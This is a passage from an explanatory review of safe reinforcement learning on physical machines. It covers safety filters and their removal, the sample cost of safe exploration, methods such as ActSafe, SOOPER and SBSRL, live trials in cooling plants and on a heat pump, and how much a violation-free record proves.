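In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another, while a central override corrected every unsafe command. When they removed the override, robots running a soft actor-critic policy had collisions in 98% of episodes.

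They identify two causes. First, the critic overvalues unsafe proposals because the override prevents their consequences, as in the heater example. Second, the override keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the replay buffer contains no examples of how to get out of one. Without the override, a single bad action can take a robot into a state where its policy has learned nothing useful.

Gadipudi and colleagues' own method addresses both causes. The buffer stores the intended and executed actions, but the policy learns only from the executed ones. The learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning, never uses the critic's value for an action that isn't in the buffer, so it cannot exploit wrong estimates of untried actions. The program supplies the missing examples by generating states in which robots are about to collide, so no robot has to enter such states during training. It then computes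 the override's action in each state and trains the policy to imitate it.

The comparison is with CBF-RL, an earlier method that trains with an override and adjusts the reward so that the policy can later run without the override. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision after the override was removed. Robots with velocity control reach the commanded velocity immediately. Robots with acceleration control have inertia, like the cart. With local sensing, a robot observes only what is near it.

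| Robots and obstacles | Sensing | Velocity control: new method | Velocity control: CBF-RL | Acceleration control: new method | Acceleration control: CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Full | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 and 4 | Local | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 and 2 | Full | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 23.7 |
| 3 and 2 | Local | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| 3 and 4 | Full | 7.3 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 67.3 |
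| 3 and 4 | Local | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 44.0 |

Each figure comes from 300 episodes. CBF-RL did much worse when robots had inertia and so had to brake well before reaching an obstacle. Some of its lower collision rates are also misleading. With three velocity-controlled robots, four obstacles and local sensing, it collided in 4.7% of episodes, but none of its robots reached their goals, compared with 95.4% under the new method.

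The new method had no collisions in its 1,800 episodes with local sensing. If all these episodes had the same risk, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 600 episodes, at 95% confidence. With full sensing, three robots and four obstacles, the method collided in 7% to 8% of episodes, so this kind of training doesn't reliably remove the need for the override. A policy trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. It also ran in teams of twenty, but the claim of no collisions doesn't cover them.

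Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a velocity-controlled robot can enter the safety margin around an obstacle without the override. Let h be the robot's distance from the edge of the margin, counted as negative inside it. The override lets h shrink by at most αh per second, where α is a constant. If the policy without the override never exceeds this rate by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α, however long the robot runs. With α at 2 per second and ν at 0.1 metres per second, the robot can go at most 5 centimetres into the margin, so a margin wider than that prevents a collision.

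Small errors therefore don't add up over time. However, ν is hard to know. Training limits the policy's average error on the made-up states, but a robot might enter states that these don't represent, so the paper's bound on the probability of a collision assumes that the made-up states cover those the robots visit.

### Keeping the override or needing it less

Many researchers would leave the override on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same override in training and afterwards, so that the agent learns to cooperate with it and choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. According to *Safety Filtering While Training*, an agent's dependence on the override is harmless if the override stays on. The paper also warns that a controller trained without an override may keep pushing against one added later, which makes the machine jerk back and forth.

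*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that training with a permanent override doesn't lower final performance if the override is permissive enough, meaning that it doesn't block actions the best safe policy needs. In the paper's two simulated tasks, an override that checked actions by simulating their consequences had no violations during training in any of five runs. An overly cautious override may lower final performance, for the same reasons that overly tight bounds may.

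The reasons for removing the override are mainly practical. Gadipudi and colleagues' central override needs every robot's position and intended action, and the number of pairs of robots it has to keep apart grows with the square of the team size. For 20 robots, one calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between commands. The trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication. If a network failure would disable the override, a policy that works without it is valuable.

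Training an agent to need fewer overrides is also worthwhile when the override stays in place, because no verifier is perfect. If a verifier misses 1% of infeasible actions, an agent that proposes them on 20% of its steps will execute about 2,000 in a million steps, compared with about 10 for an agent that proposes them on 0.1% of its steps.

For most machines, it is therefore sensible to keep the override and train the agent to rely on it less. A penalty on the size of corrections, a distance term in the actor's update or practice on made-up dangerous states can help reduce this reliance. An engineer who wants to remove the override should first test the policy without it in a simulator, as Gadipudi and colleagues did.

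A low rate of overrides during training is not enough evidence that the override can be safely removed. Even if an agent needs only one correction in 1,000 steps, the risk adds up over many steps, as it does with SPICE. Without the override, the machine would sooner or later execute an infeasible action, and the agent would then have to recover from a state that the override had always kept it out of.

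## How much learning speed does safety cost?

In several of the experiments described so far, restrictions made learning faster. Di Natale and colleagues' clipping cut the data that a bedroom controller needed by a factor of up to six or seven, and Nikonova and colleagues' rules raised the scores of game-playing agents. The designer supplied the restrictions in those experiments, and they were mostly correct. When the agent instead has to find out for itself what is safe, theoretical results show that safe exploration can need extra samples or leave the best policy out of reach.

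Suppose an agent can choose from 100 heater settings and needs 50 trials of each to estimate its reward, or 5,000 trials in all. If the designer correctly rules out 30 unsafe settings beforehand, the agent needs only 3,500. If nobody knows which settings are safe, the agent also has to measure how dangerous each one is. Suppose a setting's danger score varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.1 below the safety limit. The agent needs about 400 trials of that setting before this margin is twice the standard error of the average. If the margin is 0.05, it needs about 1,600.

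### Why checking for safety is hard in general

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking for a safe way back is NP-hard by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether each letter in a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) can be set to true or false so that every bracket is true.

Each bracket becomes a row of three rooms, one for each condition in it, and the door out of a room opens only if its condition is true. The agent takes a one-way shortcut from home to the far side of the map, so it has to come back through one room in every row. It doesn't know which letters are true, but it has some chance of getting home exactly when some combination of true and false letters makes the whole formula true. A program that could always tell whether such a trip has a way back could solve every 3SAT puzzle, and no known method solves all large ones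 quickly. With 50 letters, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Moldovan and Abbeel replace all the possible maps with a single average map to get a condition that a computer can check. Averaging alone would be unsafe. If a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked, the door on the average map opens on half of all attempts, so an agent using that map would expect to get through if it kept trying, even if the real door is locked. They therefore subtract a penalty from the estimated chance of return at each uncertain step. For a door that is open with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt.

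The corrected condition never approves an unsafe policy, but it rejects some safe ones. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way back is through a door that can be opened in four cases out of five. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and in the averaged model the door is expected to take 1.25 attempts to open. The method therefore estimates the risk at 40%, when it is really 20%, and the agent would refuse the trip even if the designer accepted a risk of 30%. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that ordinary exploration methods are also only approximate, since exploring optimally is NP-hard.

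Despite this caution, the safe explorer learned more in the Mars rover simulation. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

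The ordinary explorer did worst because it got stuck in a crater and learned little afterwards. Among the safe explorers, raising the required probability from 70% to 98% reduced the amount of uncertainty they removed by almost four fifths. These figures come from one stretch of terrain, and the ordinary explorer's result would probably be different in a simulator that returned a stuck rover to its starting point. Many simulated benchmarks do reset the agent after a failure, which makes unsafe exploration look less harmful than it would be on a physical machine.

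### What a small slack costs

Other theorists have calculated how many samples an agent needs to learn a good policy when there is a limit on its expected total cost. The number depends on how strictly the final policy must meet the limit. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines *relaxed feasibility* as allowing the final policy a small violation and *strict feasibility* as allowing none.

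*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds for an agent that learns by acting in episodes of H steps. With S states, A actions and a final reward that may fall short of the best by ε, the number of samples grows as

SAH³/ε² under relaxed feasibility

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility

Here ζ is the *slack*, the gap between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the required number of samples grows, not how many a particular machine needs. The relaxed bound matches the best possible bound for problems with no cost limit, so by this measure, a limit that the final policy may slightly exceed does not slow learning.

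Strict feasibility is demanding when the slack is small, because the agent must aim below the limit to allow for errors in its estimates. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step above a comfortable temperature adds a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected total is 10. The safest policy averages 5, so the slack ζ is 5. If the agent's cost estimates may be off by 0.1, it has to aim for 9.9. Following the safest policy in 2% of episodes is enough, because that lowers the average cost by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the agent gives up at most 2 of a possible 100.

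If the safest policy averages 9.5, the slack is only 0.5, so the agent has to follow that policy in 20% of episodes and may lose as much as 20. To bring the loss back to 2, it must reduce its estimation error to 0.01, which takes 100 times as many samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same kind of tightening for machines that run without episodes, moving the limit by an amount proportional to εζ. Its sample bound also grows as 1/ζ².

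This cost is unavoidable in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) derives a bound of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for problems with a discount factor γ, and proves that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems. That result assumes a *generative model*, which lets the agent sample the outcome of any action in any state. This is possible in a simulator but not on a physical machine. The 2026 result for learning by acting reaches the same conclusion about strict feasibility without this assumption.

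All these bounds for strict feasibility assume that the slack is above zero. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that the slack is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it is enough. If the sample bound grows as 1/ζ², using half the true slack quadruples it. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption. When costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution, its algorithm keeps total violations over T episodes to roughly √T, ignoring constants. If each violation has size 1, that allows an average of about 1 per 100 episodes over 10,000 episodes and 1 per 1,000 over a million, so violations become rarer but may never stop.

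For an engineer, the main limitation is that even strict feasibility applies only to the final policy, as noted in the first section. The methods in the rest of this section try to keep the agent within the limit during training too.

### Optimism about the machine, pessimism about the limit

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies already known to be safe and expands it. The method learns a model of the machine and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. It allows a policy only if the expected cost would stay within the limit in the worst version of the machine that is consistent with the data. Among the allowed policies, it picks the one that could take the machine through the most uncertain states and actions.

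In the medicine room at 27.9 °C, the cautious estimate from earlier, 0.00025 °C per extra watt, allows at most 400 extra watts. If the effect could be as low as 0.00015 °C per extra watt, the possible temperatures after ten minutes would span 0.01 °C with 100 extra watts and 0.04 °C with 400. ActSafe chooses 400 because the wider span makes the measured temperature more informative about the heater, even if a lower power would earn more reward.

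ActSafe explores in this way for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to maximising reward. Safety delays this switch because the agent first uses whole episodes to learn which policies are safe. An agent that only pursued reward might never expand its safe set far enough to include the best policy.

As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy that the agent can reach by repeated safe expansion. The number grows at least as fast as 1/ε² and as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The proof needs:

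- at least one policy that is safe from the start,
- Gaussian noise and limits on how sharply the machine's response and the costs can change,
- a model whose stated uncertainty contains the true machine, which a Gaussian process provides if the machine's response is smooth enough.

The guarantee holds throughout training, but it covers only a policy's average cost, so it is at the lowest of Brunke and colleagues' levels of safety.

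In the experiments closest to the theory, ActSafe used Gaussian processes to learn to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, both in simulation. It stayed within the safety limits over ten episodes of exploration. An exploration method without constraints and a version of ActSafe that relied on the average model both broke the limits but ended up with higher rewards, so pessimism reduced ActSafe's reward.

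For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. On simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each, this version had far fewer violations than the comparison methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe clearly beat an agent that pursued reward alone, because seeking uncertainty led it to explore.

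These agents first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this with supervised data collection and note that it was less than 5% of the total. At one step per second, it would still take more than two days on a machine, and somebody would have to keep the machine safe throughout.

### Starting from a cautious policy

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), avoids a separate stage of pure exploration. It begins with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent starts learning from this prior and also uses it as a backup controller.

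During an episode, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the prior then takes over. If the total reaches the limit, the prior acts instead. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. The action goes ahead if the estimate for the rest of the episode is 3, but the prior takes over if it is 4.5. An agent that has incurred little cost so far can therefore use the remaining allowance for actions that the prior would never take.

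The agent trains mostly in a learned model of the machine, where an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. If the agent can safely earn more than this, it learns not to trigger the prior. This avoids having to tune a penalty for overrides, a problem described in the previous section. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high in two tasks. With the early endings in place, the agent used the prior less as training went on.

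The agent earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while pursuing the task. This lets Wendl and colleagues bound the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost over all N episodes compared with always following the best policy. The bound grows with √N, multiplied by a factor that measures how much the agent can still learn about the machine from data. If that factor grows slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so it would allow very poor rewards during learning.

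SOOPER's safety theorem has requirements similar to ActSafe's. The noise must be Gaussian, the machine's response must be smooth with known bounds, and the model's uncertainty range must contain the true response. The prior must also meet the limit under every version of the machine that seems possible before training. If the simulator differs from the machine by more than the designer allowed for, the guarantee does not apply.

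Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER's transfer between mismatched simulators on five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They compared it with SAILR, the advantage-based method from Wagener and colleagues, and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual, all starting from the same prior. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it achieved at least as much reward as any baseline that also met the limit. On a real remote-controlled car, it roughly doubled the prior's reward while staying within the limit on average.

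Another experiment with SOOPER separates the effect of safety from that of task knowledge. It used a prior policy that had learned to reach a goal of radius 0.3 in a navigation task, then halved the radius to 0.15 to make the goal harder to find. An agent that started from the prior but used simple braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the prior as both its starting policy and its backup. Two agents that learned their policies from scratch, one with the prior as its backup and one with braking, did not converge within 200 episodes. A backup that only prevents accidents may therefore do little for learning speed, while a prior that also steers the agent roughly toward the goal can help a great deal.

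### Testing policies on a sample of models

ActSafe and SOOPER both need the worst case over infinitely many possible versions of the machine, which is usually impossible to calculate, so they approximate it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SBSRL, which instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires each policy to meet a slightly tightened limit on all of them. As data arrives, SBSRL trims each model to the range that the data still allows.

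The safety proof needs at least one of the sampled models to be close to the real machine everywhere. If the largest error in this model's predictions is ζ (here an error, not the slack), the limit must tighten by

ζ√d · T²C/σ

where d is the number of state variables, T the episode length, C the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Take a room with one state variable, 100 steps per episode, a cost of up to 1 per step and noise of 0.1 °C. Tightening the limit by only 1 would then require a model that predicts the temperature to within 0.00001 °C. The number of models needed to find such a close match also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If one variable needed 450 models, four equally difficult ones would need more than a billion.

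Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in the Gaussian-process version and 5 in the neural-network version. They chose 30 to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses, and they report that far fewer models than the theorem requires were enough to stay safe. They state that the guarantee doesn't cover the neural-network version. The theorem requires an initial policy that is safe by some margin, Gaussian noise and a known bound on how far the real machine can differ from the initial model.

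Unlike the other two methods, SBSRL maximises reward while requiring each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, this requirement does not reduce reward. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer. On the simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

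The final policy is close to the best one that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose the initial policies steer a vehicle to the left of a post, but passing on the right is quicker. Every gradual change from one route to the other includes a policy that hits the post, so the guarantee covers only the left-hand route, however long the agent trains.

On the pendulum and the pole on a cart, SBSRL came close to the best reward and stayed within the limits in all five runs. A version that checked only the average model broke the limits in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also tested the neural-network version on five harder simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. It stayed within the cost limit in every episode and earned more than SOOPER, the safe baseline. MBPO, a similar method whose safety check ignores model uncertainty, broke the limit on some tasks.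 Using more neural networks kept the pole-balancing agent further from the limit but slightly lowered its reward.

In these experiments, "safe" means that the cost stayed within a budget. In a further test on a real car, the cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget was set at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres used as obstacles. An engineer who could accept no contact would have to set the budget to zero.

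### How to measure the trade

A score for the final policy cannot show what safety cost or what it prevented. Consider two hypothetical agents that learn the same task:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 100 | 100 |
| Violations when testing the final policy | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to reach a return of 90 | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Violations by then | 40 | 2 |
| Overrides by then | 0 | 3,000 |

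Agent A broke a limit 40 times during training, although the two agents look identical in the first two rows. If each violation destroys a gearbox, training agent A destroys 38 more gearboxes than training agent B.

A fair comparison therefore uses a target return set in advance and counts the steps each agent takes to reach it and the violations that occur by then. The target might be the return of the controller the agent is meant to replace. A plot of cumulative violations against steps shows violations throughout training, including any after the agent reaches the target. If an agent never reaches the target, the results should include that failure, because an agent can avoid violations without doing its task, for example by leaving a heater off.

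Whether agent B's caution is worthwhile depends on the machine. Agent B takes 70,000 extra steps to avoid 38 violations, or about 1,800 steps for each. That is 15 minutes per violation avoided for a robot that acts twice a second, and almost 13 days for a heater that acts every ten minutes.

Overrides should be counted separately from violations. They do no direct damage, so adding them to violations would make a working verifier look dangerous, but leaving them out would hide how much the agent relies on its verifier. If every override was justified, agent B proposed 3,002 infeasible actions and the verifier missed two. If a faulty sensor raised the miss rate to 1%, the same proposals would cause about 30 violations.

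Averages can also hide damage. Suppose the cost limit is 10 per episode, and an agent has one episode with a cost of 30 followed by ten with a cost of 8 each. The average is exactly 10 because the later episodes offset the first. Stradi and colleagues therefore bound the *positive* violation, which counts only the excess above the limit and would be 20 here.

The same problem arises when researchers average many tests of one policy. Wendl and colleagues generally estimated costs by averaging 128 trajectories, which could hide one disastrous episode, just as a limit on expected cost could. In one comparison, Vignola and colleagues report the worst of five trajectories as well as the average. Only one variant in that comparison exceeded a limit, by 0.006 on average and 0.025 at worst, against a limit of 1.5.

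The count of training steps and limit violations should start with the first action on the machine. ActSafe's 200,000 warm-up steps and the recorded data that SBSRL starts from, which may come from an unsafe policy, both provide knowledge that makes later training safer. If the machine broke limits while producing that data, those violations should be included. The steps should be included too, unless the data already existed for another reason.

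Both agents in a comparison should start with the same knowledge. Wendl and colleagues ensured this by starting every method from the same policy, but in the highway test of action bounds, only the agents with bounds knew in advance where the danger was.

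## What has been shown on real equipment?

Some agents have learned on real machines, while others learned in a simulator and only then ran the policy on hardware. Only the first kind of experiment tests safe exploration, because the agent tries actions on the machine before it knows what they do. The second tests whether the simulator resembles the machine closely enough for the policy to work on it.

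In building control, tests on real equipment are rare. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues noted in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had tested most learning controllers for heating and cooling only in simulation. The exceptions they list controlled one room of an office building, one floor of another, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. They ran their own trials on two much larger systems.

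### Live trials in two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, so the companies are reporting their own results. Their agent ran two chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool a building's air. One served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows, and its reward was minus the energy used.

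Each trial lasted three months. The agent and the existing rule-based controller took turns, a day each, so the agent ran each plant for roughly 45 days and made about 13,000 decisions. With epsilon at 0.05, about 650 of these were exploratory. At each step, the program worked as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 fixed limits on the actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 measured quantities, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. The program dropped a combination if a prediction came too close to its limit. The required distance was one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions.
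3. On 95% of steps, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.
4. On the other 5%, it drew one of the remaining combinations at random, favouring those with low predicted energy use and high uncertainty.

Suppose the water must stay below 7.2 °C and the networks' predictions average 6.9 °C. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the program keeps the combination, because 6.9 + 0.2 is below the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.4 °C, the program drops the combination, even for exploration.

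Some decisions had effects that lasted much longer than 15 minutes. To protect the chillers, the program could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours, so it had to predict whether the remaining chillers would provide enough cooling. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers. The trials therefore did not test whether an agent can safely learn the decisions with the longest-lasting effects.

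The existing controller took over automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no combination passed the checks. Staff on either side could also switch the agent off, but only someone at Trane could switch it back on. Luo and colleagues do not say how often these handovers happened, so it is unclear how much the fallback contributed to the safety record.

Averaged over one of the trials, the agent kept measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. An average does not show how severe the worst violation was, but the comparison is useful because it shows what the plant's operators already accepted.

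The agent used 9% less energy than the existing controller on the campus and 13% less in the other building. To make the comparison fair, Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Engineers had also tuned the existing controller before the trials.

The agent saved more in cool weather and when demand was low, and the trials took place as the seasons changed, so the saving over a full year could be different. Suppose an agent saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. The average saving would be 13% in a trial with 80% mild hours, but only 10% over a year with equal numbers of mild and hot hours.

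Luo and colleagues chart the progress of one trial, in which the saving grew over time. This may be because the agent learned from more data, but they also mention software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible causes. The trials were too short to test each safeguard separately.

There is better evidence that the agent needed to explore. The existing controller had left months of records, but it followed fixed rules and many settings hardly varied. Networks trained on these records often ignored the settings when predicting energy use. Even improved networks could not learn how the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. Luo and colleagues then trained only on data from days when the agent was in control, although the existing controller had produced about ten times as much.

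*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on data that included the latest exploration, so the survey's description of the agent as trained offline (from recorded data) is incomplete.

### A heat pump on a test bench

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tested their method on the heat pump that cools the cabin of a battery electric vehicle, first in simulation and then on a vehicle test bench. The agent looked for the most efficient *subcooling*, which is how far the liquid refrigerant is below its condensation temperature. It had no model of the heat pump and had to keep the pressure after the compressor below a limit.

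The method expands the range of actions from one that is known to be safe. It uses a *reciprocal control barrier function*, a number B that grows steeply as the pressure approaches its limit. With the settings from the simulation, where the limit was 21 bar, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with 15 °C of subcooling and tries 0.5 °C more and 0.5 °C less, to find out which direction raises B.
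2. A Gaussian process estimates the reward for every setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. The agent looks for the most uncertain setting that might still be among the best.
3. If that setting is no riskier than those already tried, the agent goes straight to it. If it lies further towards the limit, the agent moves in that direction by only 30/B degrees.
4. It stops when B reaches 170, about 1 bar below the limit, or when the best setting stops changing. It also stops after 50 trials.

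A step towards the limit is 1 °C when B is 30 but only about 0.18 °C when B is close to 170. If the pressure is then 1.1 bar below the limit, the next step breaks the limit only if the pressure rises by more than about 6 bar per degree. Like the expansion methods in the earlier section, the method therefore depends on how sharply the machine responds. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a constant larger than 30 could lead to violations.

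The method also assumes the pressure only rises or only falls as subcooling increases. It applies only to steady operation. After each change, the agent waits until the heat pump has settled and then averages B over a minute. A brief pressure peak before that minute would not affect the average, so a designer would need a separate check for it.

On the test bench, the agent came within 2% of the best possible efficiency. Garg and colleagues report that it also handled the safety constraints effectively. They compared it with other methods only in simulation, where an unsafe method could not damage a compressor. There it needed 28% less time than random exploration and 18% less than a method guided only by uncertainty.

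In the cooling plants and the heat pump, the agent chose targets and conventional controllers worked to reach them. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, recommend a similar division for robots that press, polish or insert things. Having the learned policy set a target position or force, instead of each motor's torque, helps keep the robot stable. But the conventional controller then provides part of the safety, so success is weaker evidence that an agent could safely drive the motors directly.

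### A feasible set computed in advance

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, trained an agent on a laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, meaning it can move in only one way. They wanted hard limits to hold throughout training. Their definition of an unsafe state includes dead ends.

*Model predictive control* uses a model of the machine to plan a sequence of actions that stays within the limits. Planning at every step can take too long for a machine that needs new commands many times a second, so Schäfer and colleagues did these calculations before training. They found the feasible set, which contains every combination of state and action from which the rig could stay within its limits. While the agent learned, a filter moved any action outside this set back into it.

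For the cart from the earlier sections, such a set would list the safe accelerations for every distance and speed, so the filter would only have to look them up. The lookup takes almost no time, and it still prevents dead ends because the calculation that produced the set covered the whole stopping distance.

Schäfer and colleagues report that the agent explored successfully and converged to a stable policy on the rig. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn on hardware while a filter with a long prediction horizon corrects its actions. However, the filter depends on an accurate mathematical model, which is much easier to obtain for a laboratory rig than for a worn production machine.

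The size of the set is another obstacle. One moving part has a position and a speed, and its motor adds one action. If a program stores the set as a grid with 100 values for each of these three numbers, it has to check a million combinations. A robot arm with seven joints has seven of each, so its grid would have 10⁴² combinations. A larger machine would need a more compact description of the set, or a rougher one that excludes some safe actions.

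### Robots that can afford to fail

The four-legged robot and the test cars from earlier sections show that learning on hardware is possible, but those machines could withstand their mistakes. The same mistakes by a half-tonne factory robot would do far more damage.

Training in simulation avoids most of this damage. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns an object to a required position without dropping it. The training of its safety filters used thousands of simulated environments in parallel, and the tests took place both in simulation and on the real hand. A network Q estimates how safe an action u is in state x, and the filter requires

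Q(x, u) ≥ β · Q(x, safe action)

where β is at least 0 and below 1. If the safe action has a value of 10 and β is 0.9, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 9. Otherwise it searches for an acceptable action between the proposed one and the safe one. A higher β makes it intervene earlier. The filter also uses a pessimistic estimate of Q, based on the worst part of the range of outcomes that the network predicts.

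This arrangement protects the real hand from early exploration, but it depends on what the network learned from simulated drops. If real objects are more slippery than simulated ones, the network may overestimate how safe a loose grip is. The tests therefore measure how well the filter transfers to the real hand, not how many objects the hand would drop if it learned without a simulator.

### Savings in data centres

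The largest claimed savings come from data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) traces much of the interest to a 2016 report that neural-network recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by 40%. It adds that the claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, but many of them worked for Google or DeepMind.

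*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites a more recent saving of 14% to 21%, achieved in a working data centre in 2025 with offline reinforcement learning. This suggests that a learned policy can improve on existing control, but offline learning avoids the problem of exploring safely.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. It also notes that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to the energy a site saves.

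### How much does a run without violations prove?

Suppose an agent breaks no limit in n independent trials. If the probability of a violation in each trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). After 100 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

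| Trials without a violation | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

If an agent ran a cooling plant for 45 days without damaging a chiller, the rule would allow for damage on up to 6.7% of days, or about once every 15 days. A longer trial without damage would lower this limit. Counting the 13,000 five-minute steps instead of the days would not, because the limit becomes one in about 4,300 steps, which also take about 15 days.

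Serious failures should be much rarer than that. To show with 95% confidence that an agent damages a chiller less than once in ten years, engineers would need 30 years of operation without damage. They could collect this from 120 similar plants in three months if the agent ran all of them every day. If damage occurred once, the upper limit on the yearly damage rate after n years would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47 years.

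The trials must also be independent. Suppose a chiller is in danger only during heat waves, and the 45 days include two of them. Then only two trials count, and the exact upper limit is 78% per heat wave. The cooling trials ran between warmer and cooler seasons, so they provide less evidence about weeks of extreme heat.

Learning adds another difficulty because it changes the policy. With daily retraining, a 45-day trial covers up to 45 different policies. The rule still gives an upper bound on their average risk if the days are otherwise independent, but the last policy could be more dangerous than the rest. One day without a violation only rules out a daily risk above 95%. To test the final policy, engineers have to stop training and start counting again.

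### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three is valid only if readers see every trial. Suppose 20 laboratories test the same method and each has a 50% chance of damaging its machine. About ten will have no damage. If only those ten publish, readers will calculate that the risk is at most 26%, about half the true figure. Zhang and colleagues point out that data on failures and near misses are scarce for robots controlled by large vision and language models, and call for standard measures of force and violations.

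A trial can also be too easy to show whether an agent is safe. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the heater in the medicine room cannot warm the room above 25 °C even at full power. An agent could act at random all winter without reaching the 28 °C limit, and that would not show whether it would be safe in spring. Researchers can help readers judge how demanding a trial was by reporting how close the machine came to each limit and how often the verifier intervened.

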